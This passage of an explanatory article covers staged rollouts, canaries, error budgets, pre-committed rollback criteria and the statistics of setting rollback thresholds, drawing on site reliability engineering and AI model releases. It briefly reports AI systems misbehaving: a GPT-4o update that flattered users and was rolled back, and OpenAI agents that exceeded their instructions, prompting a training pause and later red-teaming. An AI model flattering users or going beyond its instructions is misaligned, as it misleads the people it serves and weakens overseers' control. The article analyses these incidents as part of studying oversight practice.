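# Pre-committed rollback criteria and discretionary judgment under commercial pressure

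## How staged releases and rollbacks work

A rollback returns software users from a new version to an earlier one that already worked. Companies that run large online services do this routinely, and developers of AI models now do it too. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update made the model flatter people, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

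A developer can write a rollback criterion, which states what observation, over what period, triggers a return to the old version. The criterion is pre-committed if the developer fixes it before release and sets a penalty or a procedure for departing from it. Alternatively, the people in charge can use discretionary judgment, waiting for the evidence and deciding case by case. The difference matters most when the new version is bringing in revenue or keeping up with a competitor, because the people deciding then have reasons to keep it that are unrelated to whether it works.

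Much of the practical knowledge about rollbacks comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline Google developed for running large software services to measured reliability targets. SRE is a good place to start because the faults it handles are simpler than those of AI models.

### Faults that testing misses

Developers test software before they release it, but the tests miss some faults. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, says this is partly because a test environment is not identical to the live service and tests rarely cover every situation users will create. Some faults appear only under heavy traffic, such as when two processes try to write to the same database record at once. Others affect only certain users. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, gives the example of a release that fails only for people with an apostrophe in their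 names. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a Google Calendar outage that occurred despite extensive testing, because the tests followed a different path from real use. Google's reliability engineers now assume that any new release may contain a bug.

Live use is therefore the last test, and a staged rollout limits how many people it exposes to the new version. The developer releases that version to a growing share of users and checks the results at each step. The small share of traffic that gets the new version first is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of gas. The rest of the traffic, still on the old version, is the control. If the canary does badly compared with the control, the developer stops the rollout and returns the canary's users to the old version. Walcer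 and colleagues describe a case in which Google engineers skipped this process. The engineers were "pretty sure" that a change to YouTube's caching settings was harmless and released it everywhere at once, which crippled YouTube for 13 minutes.

Google gives an example in which a defect makes 20% of requests fail. If everybody gets the new version, the service's overall error rate is 20%. If only a canary with 5% of the traffic gets it, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 20% = 1%, assuming the old version makes no errors. Using the canary therefore reduces both the damage and the signal of a defect in the overall error rate by a factor of twenty.

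An engineer who watches only the total failure rate may well miss this defect, because real services always have some failures. The example mobile-game service in Google's *Implementing SLOs* fails on almost 3% of requests over four weeks. If a 5% canary of that service had this defect, the total would rise from about 2.9% to about 3.7%, which could look like ordinary variation. Splitting the same figures by version makes the fault obvious, because roughly 3% of requests fail in the control and 20% in the canary.

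The control has to run at the same time as the canary because people use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday. If a developer replaced the old version outright and compared errors before and after, the comparison would include the effect of the day of the week as well as that of the release. Canary and control often share databases and networks, so a bad canary can also harm the control, and the gap between them may shrink when the problem is most severe. Google therefore also wants engineers to check the service against an absolute standard.

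### Service level objectives and error budgets

That standard is usually a service level objective (SLO), a numerical reliability target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. The error budget is the amount of failure that the SLO permits. Google gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target that receives 3 million requests in four weeks. Its budget is 0.1% of 3 million, or 3,000 failed requests, so an outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half of it. A target of 100% would be a mistake because changes are the biggest cause of outages, so meeting it would require never changing the service.

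A canary slows the rate at which the defective version uses up this budget. Three million requests in four weeks is about 4,460 an hour. A version that fails 20% of them would use up the budget in under three and a half hours if it served all traffic, but would take almost three days if it served only 5%. Google also asks organisations to agree, in a written error budget policy, to use the budget to guide their decisions.

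### Responses other than a full rollback

A developer has several alternatives to rolling back a bad release. One is to fix forward, which means leaving the new version up while writing a repair, then releasing the repair as a newer version. With an AI model, the developer can often apply a quicker partial remedy by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that it places ahead of a conversation and that partly determine the model's behaviour. This takes no retraining, and OpenAI did it as a stopgap the night before it began the full GPT-4o rollback.

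An edit to a system prompt is also a release and can go wrong like any other. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problems. Four days later the company removed the instruction, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after it ran a wider set of evaluations and one showed a 3% drop.

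*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a wider range of responses for AI models that people use through an interface the developer controls. The developer can block particular users, serve only approved ones or limit requests per hour. It can remove features, for instance by filtering dangerous outputs, reducing how much text the model handles at once or stopping customers from training it further. It can also forbid high-stakes uses. It can suspend the model by taking it off the market or cutting power to the machines that run it and, in the extreme case, it can destroy the model.

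O'Brien and colleagues don't give rollback its own category in this scheme, but include it as a fallback for users who lose access to the newer model. In one hypothetical case, evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen leads to an emergency meeting. Customers with safety-critical uses then keep their access, while everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has dealt with the problem. Treating rollback as a fallback makes sense for the dangers they have in mind, because going back only helps if the old version lacks the fault, and an older model may well share a dangerous capability with its successor. They therefore allow the developer to shut down previous versions as well when nobody can tell whether reverting would solve the problem.

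### Why engineers roll back first

SRE practice clearly favors rolling back a release that behaves unexpectedly. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises teams to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" so that the service recovers sooner. Finding the cause may take hours or weeks, and users gain nothing from enduring the problem in the meantime.

Hilton argues for rolling back rather than fixing forward mostly because of how people work in an emergency. A developer fixing forward writes code with an anxious manager beside the desk while another thousand users hit the error every minute, so mistakes are almost inevitable. Google has repeatedly seen hurried fixes fail to cure the fault or make it worse. Even a fix that works leaves the service running code that hasn't gone through the usual testing and may hide further bugs, while the old version has at least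 been used in production.

Google therefore requires only reasonable suspicion of an error for a rollback, and the team that rolls back can justify it with just a note of the problem it saw. Nobody is supposed to treat the request as an attack on whoever wrote the code. If asking for a rollback meant accusing a colleague, people would presumably wait longer to ask.

This process depends on being able to roll back easily and safely, which sometimes isn't possible. If a release changes the structure of a database, the old version of the program may not work with the new structure. Hilton recommends releasing in two steps. The team first releases a version whose only change is that it can handle both structures. It then changes the database and releases the version with the new features, so there is always a safe version to return to. Teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks should also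 do it once for practice, while nothing is wrong.

Walcer and colleagues draw a caution from a 2016 YouTube outage, in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding traffic and set off a cascade of further failures. A remedy should be no riskier than the severity of the fault justifies. A rollback usually meets that standard, but only if someone has tried it beforehand.

### What is harder with AI models

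Almost everything in the SRE approach depends on counting failures. When a web server fails, it usually returns a numerical error code, which a program can count. But a language model returns a worse or fawning answer in the same way as a good one, with no error code to mark it.

In August 2025, three infrastructure bugs were degrading Claude's answers. Anthropic already tested changes on small canary groups and ran benchmarks, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that these evaluations did not capture the problems users were describing, in part because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Complaints began early in the month but looked like normal variation in feedback, so Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. By then, a bug that had initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, was spreading, and in its worst hour it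 affected 16%. Privacy rules that limited which conversations engineers could read slowed the search further. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, an error that a program can detect, and Anthropic has since added a test for it. The company eventually rolled back the changes behind two of the bugs and released a fix for the third.

A canary still limits how many people a bad model reaches, but it may not produce a number that anyone can compare. Overlapping changes make comparison even harder. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had three faulty changes to Claude Code in circulation within a few weeks. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic found that together they looked like a broad, patchy decline. Google advises running one canary at a time to avoid this confusion, but an AI developer that is changing its models,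 prompts and serving software at the same time will find that advice hard to follow.

A rollback also takes away a version that people and businesses may depend on. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice. People who use a model this way probably grow attached to how one version talks, and some will prefer the version the developer wants to withdraw. Businesses may find that a product they built on the new model stops working on the old one. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before much had been built on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is part of many other products.

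Rollbacks also take time. In *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice*, Schaevitz (2017) estimated that recovering from a bad change takes minutes for settings that engineers can alter on a running system, hours for programs on a company's servers, and about a day for software on users' own devices. ChatGPT's models run on servers, yet the return to the earlier GPT-4o took around 24 hours. OpenAI said this was to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Even if a company acts as soon as a rollback criterion is met, some people may still have the bad version the next day.

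A developer cannot roll back a model whose weights have been published or stolen. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can keep running the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their scheme for this reason. They advise developers to require any partner company that holds the weights to comply with decisions to withdraw or restrict the model.

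A developer that does keep control can let either a program or a person decide whether to roll back a release. In Google's canary example, software can compare the two error rates and reverse the release automatically, or it can alert an engineer. O'Brien and colleagues see uses for both. Automatic triggers suit failures that spread too fast for people to meet and decide, and they also help a developer keep its commitments. People are better placed to act when the monitoring has missed the problem or the case needs careful thought. For any release, then, the developer has to settle who or what decides on a rollback, either before the release or once trouble has started.

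## What makes a rollback criterion pre-committed

A complete rollback criterion specifies a threshold, which measure of quality to use, whose conversations to count, what to compare them with and how long to wait. The developer has to settle all of these before release, while nobody yet knows which choices will favour the release. If the criterion says only "We will roll back if quality drops by 5%", people can argue about the rest once a release is in trouble.

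### The parts of a complete criterion

Suppose a company is about to update a chatbot and worries that the new version will agree with users who are wrong. Its criterion might read as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

> On each of the 14 days of the staged rollout, an automated grader checks 20,000 randomly chosen health conversations from each of the new and old versions. It counts those in which the chatbot endorses a user's factual mistake. If the new version's share exceeds the old version's by 2 percentage points or more over any full day, the release manager on duty returns everyone to the old version within four hours. The manager may wait only if the head of data engineering confirms in writing that a fault in the grader or the sampling caused the gap. The heads of product and safety must both sign any change to this criterion, and the change applies only to later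 releases.

This criterion has nine parts. The metric is the share of conversations with an endorsed mistake, the population is conversations about health, the comparison is with the old version on the same day, and the threshold is 2 percentage points. The time window is a full day. The action is to return everyone to the old version within four hours, and the person responsible is the release manager on duty. The only exception is a fault in the measurement, and the criterion's last sentence gives the procedure for amending it.

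If the company leaves out any of these, it regains some discretion. Without a metric, it has promised only to roll back if the chatbot becomes too agreeable. It will have several relevant figures, such as user ratings, complaints and the number of people who come back the next day, and a manager who wants to keep the release can pick whichever looks best.

The choice of population alone can decide the outcome. Suppose the new version's rate of endorsing mistakes is 10 percentage points higher in health conversations, which make up 5% of the total, and unchanged in the rest. The increase in health conversations is five times the threshold, but the increase across all conversations is only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, well below it.

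Without a stated baseline, the manager can compare the new version with a bad week last spring or a competitor's chatbot. Without a threshold, everyone may agree that the difference is real but disagree about whether it is big enough to matter. A missing time window is probably the most tempting omission to exploit, because someone can always argue for one more day of data. The release then stays up while the team waits, even though nobody has decided to keep it.

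A criterion that ends with "the team will review the release" commits the company to a review but not to a rollback. If the criterion doesn't say who must act, the engineers and executives may each wait for the other to act.

Graders do break, and a team looking at an obviously false reading will probably ignore the criterion whether or not the text allows it. Deleting the exception therefore probably wouldn't make the criterion stricter in practice. Writing it down limits overrides to one kind of case and makes a particular person responsible for confirming that the case applies. The amendment procedure matters for a similar reason. Without one, somebody can raise the threshold from 2 to 3 on the afternoon that the gap reaches 2.4.

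Even the complete version leaves room for judgment. Someone decided what the grader counts as a mistake, and the head of data engineering has to decide whether a fault explains the gap. Both questions are much narrower than whether to withdraw a product that is selling well.

### Written in advance, public, binding and automatic

Companies use the word "commitment" for rules with different properties. A rule is written in advance if its text existed before the release. It is public if outsiders can read it, binding if departing from it has negative consequences or requires a procedure, and automatic if a program carries it out without waiting for a person. A pre-committed rollback criterion has to be binding and, in practice, written in advance, but it doesn't have to be public or automatic.

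Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has rollback criteria that are automatic but not public. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a software release system in which every team must define in advance the metrics that indicate success or failure, the rollout plan and the steps to take if the release fails. The system checks each stage and automatically starts a rollback if one fails. Some teams set a lower tolerance for errors and accept the false alarms that result. Outsiders can't learn what error rate triggers a rollback for any particular service.

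OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for pausing the training and testing of models. It doesn't cover released models. When monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". One strength of the rule is that a team can't carry on merely because the evidence is unclear. But the pause isn't automatic, because people have to carry it out, and it isn't clearly binding, because OpenAI mentions no penalty or procedure for a team that doesn't pause.

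An unwritten rule can still bind people. Many software teams avoid releasing on Fridays by custom, and an engineer who releases anyway may have to spend the weekend repairing the damage and then explain the decision. Conversely, an automatic rollback isn't binding if any engineer can switch it off without asking permission or giving a reason.

Publishing a rule can help make it binding, since outsiders can then object when the company breaks it. That only works if the rule is precise enough for them to tell whether it has been broken.

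### Thresholds that determine a decision and thresholds that inform it

A company can state every part of a criterion and still leave open what it will do when a measurement reaches the threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds that determine a decision from thresholds that inform it. A threshold determines the decision if a strict rule based on it alone requires the action once it is reached. It informs the decision if decision-makers weigh it alongside other considerations, or if reaching it only obliges them to notify someone, such as the board or a regulator.

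In the chatbot example, a 2-point gap determines the decision because the release manager must then roll back. The company could instead have the manager report the gap to the board, which would weigh it against customer demand and a competitor's launch next week. The company could then keep the release and truthfully claim that it had set a threshold and followed its procedure. Such a threshold can still be pre-committed, but the company has committed only to telling the board.

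The main argument for letting a threshold determine the decision is that it limits motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for a conclusion one already wants. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to set limits in advance. A developer that has spent heavily on a model will be inclined to read ambiguous evidence as reassuring, and can more easily be honest about how much risk is too much before a particular model is at stake.

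The main argument against strict rules is that they are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. Koessler and colleagues focus mainly on risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of a given harm. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than thresholds based on what a model can do (capability thresholds), but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

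This objection is weaker for many rollback criteria. An engineer can count failed requests in a canary far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a cyberattack, so it makes sense to let the count determine the outcome. The reliability of a flattery measure is somewhere in between. A company that doesn't trust its grader may reasonably use the result only to inform a decision, but it should then describe the threshold as advisory.

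The Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' own trade body, uses the weaker wording. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Forum treats thresholds as points at which potential risks "warrant deeper inspection", and in some cases stronger safeguards, and says they "inform key decisions" about development and deployment. Part of the reason may be that nobody has settled on specific thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate.

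### Google's error budget policy

Site reliability engineers have had longer to work out what a written policy needs. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a model policy for a mobile game whose developers release server code daily and app versions weekly. If the service exceeds its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its SLO.

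During the halt, the team may release only security fixes and fixes for P0 issues, the highest-priority bugs, for which everyone drops other work. Google halts other releases because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages.

Thurgood has separate rules for what the team works on. It must work on reliability if, for instance, its own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. It may continue developing features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or a service run by another team that has already frozen its own releases. As written, these allowances affect only how engineers spend their time, so a team could keep writing features during a halt it did not cause, but could not release them.

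The team must also write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. The postmortem must include at least one top-priority task to address the root cause. If people disagree about how to calculate the budget or what actions the policy requires, the chief technology officer (CTO) decides.

This policy is binding but not automatic. People stop the releases, and a team that disagrees has to take the argument to a senior executive instead of carrying on. Thurgood also gives a date for revisiting the policy, about a year after its approval, but no procedure for changing it sooner. The most noticeable gap is that the policy doesn't say who declares the halt.

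The policy also doesn't require a rollback. A team could follow it by stopping every new release while the faulty version kept serving all its users. Reverting that version would itself be a change, so during a halt the team would presumably have to treat it as a P0 issue. An error budget policy like this protects users from further bad releases, but the team needs a separate criterion for rolling back one that is already live.

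### When the policy favours speed

Another set of Google examples shows how much depends on the exact wording. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through four hypothetical cases for a service with a 99.9% target that normally fails on 0.05% of requests, which is half its budget. Their policy has four thresholds:

1. Automated alerts warn the reliability engineers that the service may miss its SLO.
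2. The reliability engineers conclude that they need help and bring in the developers.
3. The service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the root cause, so the reliability engineers block releases.
4. The service has used up its 90-day budget and nobody has found the root cause, so they ask executives for more of the developers' time.

In one case, another team's bad release makes half of all requests fail for an hour, until that team rolls it back. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, a 0.1% budget allows the equivalent of 0.72 hours of total failure. The outage uses 0.5 hours, about 70% of the budget, and normal errors take the service over the limit. Releases still continue if the reliability engineers judge this kind of fault to be rare or well enough controlled. Tipton and Bramley explain that this is deliberate, because the policy "errs on the side of development velocity" and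 blocking releases only because the 30-day budget had run out would go against that.

If nobody can find the cause of the same outage after a week of investigation, however, the reliability engineers pause feature releases until the outage has passed out of the 30-day window. Users suffer equally in both cases, but the response depends on whether the engineers understand the fault. This is sensible, since a known and repaired fault is less likely to return. But it requires somebody to judge whether the explanation is good enough, at a time when accepting it would let everyone get back to releasing features.

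Thurgood's policy has no such condition. It would halt the same service's releases after either outage, because the service would have exceeded its four-week budget. Both are teaching examples, which Google dated eleven days apart in February 2018, and Tipton and Bramley warn that a team aiming for very high availability would probably write a different policy. But a reader who knew only that a company "uses error budgets" could not tell which of these outcomes to expect.

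A slower fault shows most clearly how halting releases differs from reversing one. A bad change raises the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.15%. The engineers are notified on about the fifth day, when the service has used up its seven-day budget, and the developers join them two days later. They suspect a performance problem and write improvements, which reach users on day 16 and don't help. By then the service has had two weeks of daily releases, and rolling them all back is impractical. On day 20 the 30-day budget runs out and the reliability engineers block new releases. The fault is still there on day 60, when they go to the executives.

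The halt therefore comes at least four days after the team can no longer roll back. A 30-day budget is a reasonable way to decide whether to slow down, but a rollback criterion needs a window short enough that rolling back is still practical. Comparing a canary with a control might have caught this fault on the first day, because the failure rate had tripled.

In the remaining case, brief bursts of errors occur at each release but are too small to threaten the SLO. The reliability engineers may adjust the alert so that it fires only for a longer or faster loss of budget, but they should not treat the problem as solved just because the errors stop between releases. They can therefore change a threshold on their own authority. That is harmless for an alert about small bursts, but it would be a poor rule for the chatbot criterion, because relaxing that threshold could keep a harmful release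 in place.

Tipton and Bramley recommend testing any policy against hypothetical cases like these before adopting it, to find unclear wording and unexpected results. This takes little effort and would expose most of the gaps that appear when a criterion is missing a part.

### Changes that the criterion does not cover

Cloudflare already had automatic rollbacks for software when it suffered two large outages in late 2025. In both, the harmful change was to configuration, the settings that control how the software behaves. Cloudflare sent such changes to its whole network within seconds rather than in stages.

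Cloudflare (2025) reported on 18 November that a change to database permissions that day had caused a query to return duplicate entries. The query produced a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection software, which the company rebuilt every five minutes and sent across its network. The duplicates pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic crashed. An automated test detected trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic. But the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. At 14:30 they restored most traffic by manually inserting an earlier version of the file. Cloudflare had a good version to return to, but no rule that detecting the problem should trigger a rollback.

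On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Its engineers were gradually increasing the amount of data that the network's security software could hold for inspection when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which has no gradual rollout. This triggered an old bug and caused about 25 minutes of failures for customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves (Cloudflare, 2025). The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the switch they used, but nobody had ever applied that switch to a rule of that type.

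Cloudflare had told hundreds of customers about reforms that it believed would have helped prevent the second outage, but it hadn't finished them. After that outage, it stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them. As with Google's error budget, the halt guarded against further harm after engineers had reversed the bad change.

The chatbot criterion could easily have the same gap, since it mentions a new version but doesn't define one. If the company edits the system prompt next month, someone can argue that the model is the same and the criterion doesn't apply. Anthropic made this kind of change when it added an instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's answers. A criterion therefore has to state which changes it covers as well as which users.

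In December 2025 Cloudflare promised to bring configuration changes under the staged process by the end of March 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reported that the work was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually while checking the network's health, and by default rolls them back automatically if something goes wrong. If the network can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last working one if possible.

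Cloudflare says that under the new arrangement, internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", whereas its plan in December had been to control any configuration change. Teams can add a risky kind of configuration to Snapstone when someone identifies it through a review or experience, so some dangerous changes may stay outside it until somebody notices them. The judgment that the work would have prevented both outages is also Cloudflare's own.

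Cloudflare also made a set of internal engineering rules mandatory, on the grounds that "rules without enforcement are suggestions". AI tools check code against the rules, and people must do an additional review of any code that appears to break one. The rules are binding in the sense used here because an engineer who departs from them has to follow a procedure.

### "When we are confident"

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This was a condition for restarting training rather than a rollback criterion, but a company could easily use the same wording about a model it had withdrawn.

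The sentence names an action, resuming, and gives a general idea of what must come first. OpenAI didn't specify which safeguards it meant, how it would measure them or what result would be good enough, and "we" could be a security team or the chief executive. The closest thing to a metric is the company's own confidence, which nobody outside can observe. Although the statement was public, OpenAI could have resumed on any date and nobody could have shown that it had broken its word.

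OpenAI's own report was more concrete. In a passage quoted by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company committed to keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap in its network controls was closed and had done additional red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). An outsider with access could at least check whether these things had happened. But OpenAI did not say what result would count as a pass or who would decide. Read literally, the red-teaming condition would be met even if the tests found new ways through the company's defences.

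OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards, Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The condition provides no way to tell whether these were minor or should have delayed the restart. OpenAI later described a required safety review at each stage of development, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still refers to holding models back when the company needs more time to meet "our safety standards".

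Vague wording is defensible in the first days after an incident, because the company may not yet know what went wrong and could choose the wrong test. It could still name the person who will decide and a date by which it will publish the test. That test might require an outside team to spend ten working days trying to reach the internet from the training system, and allow the head of security to approve a restart only if every attempt failed. People could dispute whether ten days was enough, but they would know whether the company had followed the test.

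## How a rollback threshold is set

The chatbot criterion described earlier had an invented threshold of 2 percentage points. A company setting a real threshold has to justify choosing 2 rather than 1 or 5. A lower threshold catches more bad releases but also reverts more sound ones. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how often releases go wrong, and how much data the canary supplies.

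### The cost rule

Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the release is bad. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, which here means reverting a sound release, and C_miss the cost of keeping a bad one. If the team rolls back, it has made a mistake only if the release is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it keeps the release, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Rolling back is cheaper when

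(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

This applies a general principle from Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, that a classification program should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The short formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost.

Suppose a false alarm (reverting a good release) does 2 units of harm and a miss (keeping a bad one) does 18. The team should then roll back once p, the probability that the release is bad, exceeds 2 / (2 + 18) = 10%, even though a release just above that threshold is almost 90% likely to be fine. To see why, consider ten releases that each have a 10% chance of being bad. On average, nine are good and one is bad, so reverting all ten does 9 × 2 = 18 units of harm and keeping all ten does 1 × 18 = 18. Above 10%, reverting does less harm on average.

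A false alarm wastes an investigation and delays whatever the release improved. A miss harms users until somebody notices the problem another way. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so the units could be dollars, engineers' hours or injured users. People will disagree about how bad each error is, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch may well estimate this differently from a user.

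The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a threshold calculated directly from the costs is safe only in theory, when the data are representative and plentiful and the probabilities are calibrated. Calibrated means, for example, that about one in ten of the releases given a 10% chance of being bad turns out to be bad. A company that has released only eight models has too few releases to check this reliably.

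### Counting rare failures

To calculate p from a canary, the team needs to know how often a sound release would produce the same results by chance. Suppose the old model fails seriously in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, for instance by telling someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the canary handles 500,000 conversations a day. The team should expect 10 serious failures a day if the new model fails at the same rate, and 20 if the rate has doubled. For now, this example assumes that the company's detector finds every failure and never flags a good answer, although no real detector is that accurate.

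The count will vary from day to day even if nothing changes. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. When λ failures are expected, the probability of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 10, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, so a day with 13 failures is not unusual. The probability of 18 or more failures is about 1.4% if the release is sound and 70% if the rate has doubled, so a threshold of 18 causes a false alarm on roughly one day in 70 and misses a doubled rate on three days in ten.

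Real failures probably cluster more than the Poisson model assumes. A single user may provoke the same failure 12 times in an afternoon, or a news story may send thousands of people to the chatbot with the same dangerous question. Clustering makes high counts more common than the model predicts, so a threshold of 18 would have a false-alarm rate above 1.4%. Counting affected users instead of failures removes some of the clustering.

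### Why the cost rule gives 15

The threshold of 18 took no account of the costs, or of how often releases are bad. Suppose the company's past releases suggest a 10% chance, before any canary data arrive, that a new model has doubled the failure rate. Statisticians call this starting probability a prior. The team updates it using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing N failures if the rate has doubled divided by the probability of seeing N if it hasn't. Most of the Poisson formula cancels, leaving

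2^N × e^(−10).

Each additional failure doubles the ratio. The prior probability that the rate has doubled is 10%, which is also the threshold at which the cost rule recommends a rollback, so any evidence against the release is enough to justify one. At 14 failures the ratio is 0.74, which is mild evidence that the release is sound. The probability falls to 7.6%, and the team keeps the release. At 15 failures the ratio is 1.49, which is mild evidence that the release is bad. The probability rises to 14.2%, and the team rolls back.

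| Roll back at | False alarm on one day | False alarm within 14 daily checks | Doubled rate caught on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 failures | 8.3% | 70% | 90% |
| 18 failures | 1.4% | 18% | 70% |
| 20 failures | 0.3% | 5% | 53% |

A threshold of 18 suits a team that wants few false alarms and accepts whatever misses follow, while 15 suits a team that wants the lowest total loss, given that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm in these figures. Averaged over sound and bad releases, the loss per check is 0.34 units with a threshold of 15 and 0.56 units with 18. A team that waits for 18 failures will keep a release that has produced 17, even though the chance that its failure rate has doubled is then about 40%.

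Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and priors affect the best decision only through a single ratio, in which the probability of each case is multiplied by the cost of getting it wrong. Here that ratio is (10% × 18) / (90% × 2) = 1. The cost rule would give a threshold of 18 if a miss cost no more than a false alarm, or if the costs stayed at 2 and 18 but only 1% of releases doubled the rate. A team that chooses a threshold of 18 because a 1.4% false-alarm rate sounds respectable is acting as if something like one of these conditions held, perhaps without having considered it.

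A rough estimate of the harm a bad model does is enough to set the threshold in this example, though people often object that nobody can put a number on that harm. Each additional failure doubles the strength of the evidence, so doubling C_miss to 36 lowers the threshold from 15 to 14, and halving it to 9 raises the threshold to 16. A team that can only say whether a miss is nearer to ten or to a hundred times as bad as a false alarm can still get within a few failures of the right threshold.

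The example simplifies the decision by allowing only two possibilities. A real release might raise the failure rate by 30% or multiply it by ten, and the harm would depend on the size of the increase.

### Checking more than once

The risk of a false alarm accumulates over a two-week rollout, so the figures for one day are misleading. If the team checks each day's count against a threshold of 18, a sound release has a 98.6% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing 14 times in a row is 0.986^14, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 15 raises that chance to about 70%, so the company would revert most of its sound releases.

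The cost rule still holds, but the calculation that gave 15 assumed that the team would look once and then either keep the release or revert it for good. A team that can look again tomorrow risks only one more day of harm by waiting, much less than the full harm of a miss, so it should want stronger evidence before acting today.

The easiest remedy is to choose the daily threshold based on the total false-alarm risk across all 14 checks. A threshold of 20 lowers that risk to about 5%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a doubled rate on the first day from 70% to 53%. The team can also divide the risk unevenly among the checks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, discussed below, includes a rule that allots very little of it to the early checks and saves most of it for the last day.

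Dividing up the risk works only if the team knows in advance how often it will look, but engineers watching a live release tend to look whenever they are worried. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed for a single use because they wanted to catch faults early. The researchers simulated 100 canaries in which the data for both software versions came from the same distribution, so any detected difference was a false alarm. Two standard tests with a nominal error rate of 5%, run after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 per version, raised 64 and 57 false alarms.

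### Tests that allow continuous checking

A sequential test lets the team look as often as it likes without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm beyond a chosen limit. One version uses the same likelihood ratio as before. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a general form of it for events that arrive over time. For a doubled rate, it is

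2^N × e^(−L),

where N is the number of failures since the canary began and L is the number expected by now from a sound release. The team rolls back when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the largest false-alarm risk it will accept over the entire life of the test. If α is 5%, it rolls back at 20.

A gambling example shows why this works. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the release is bad. The money doubles with each failure and shrinks steadily between failures. If the release is sound, the expected gains and losses cancel, so gamblers still have $1 on average at any later time. At most one in 20 can ever reach $20, because otherwise the average would be above $1. This limit covers the whole game, so it holds however often anyone checks the balance.

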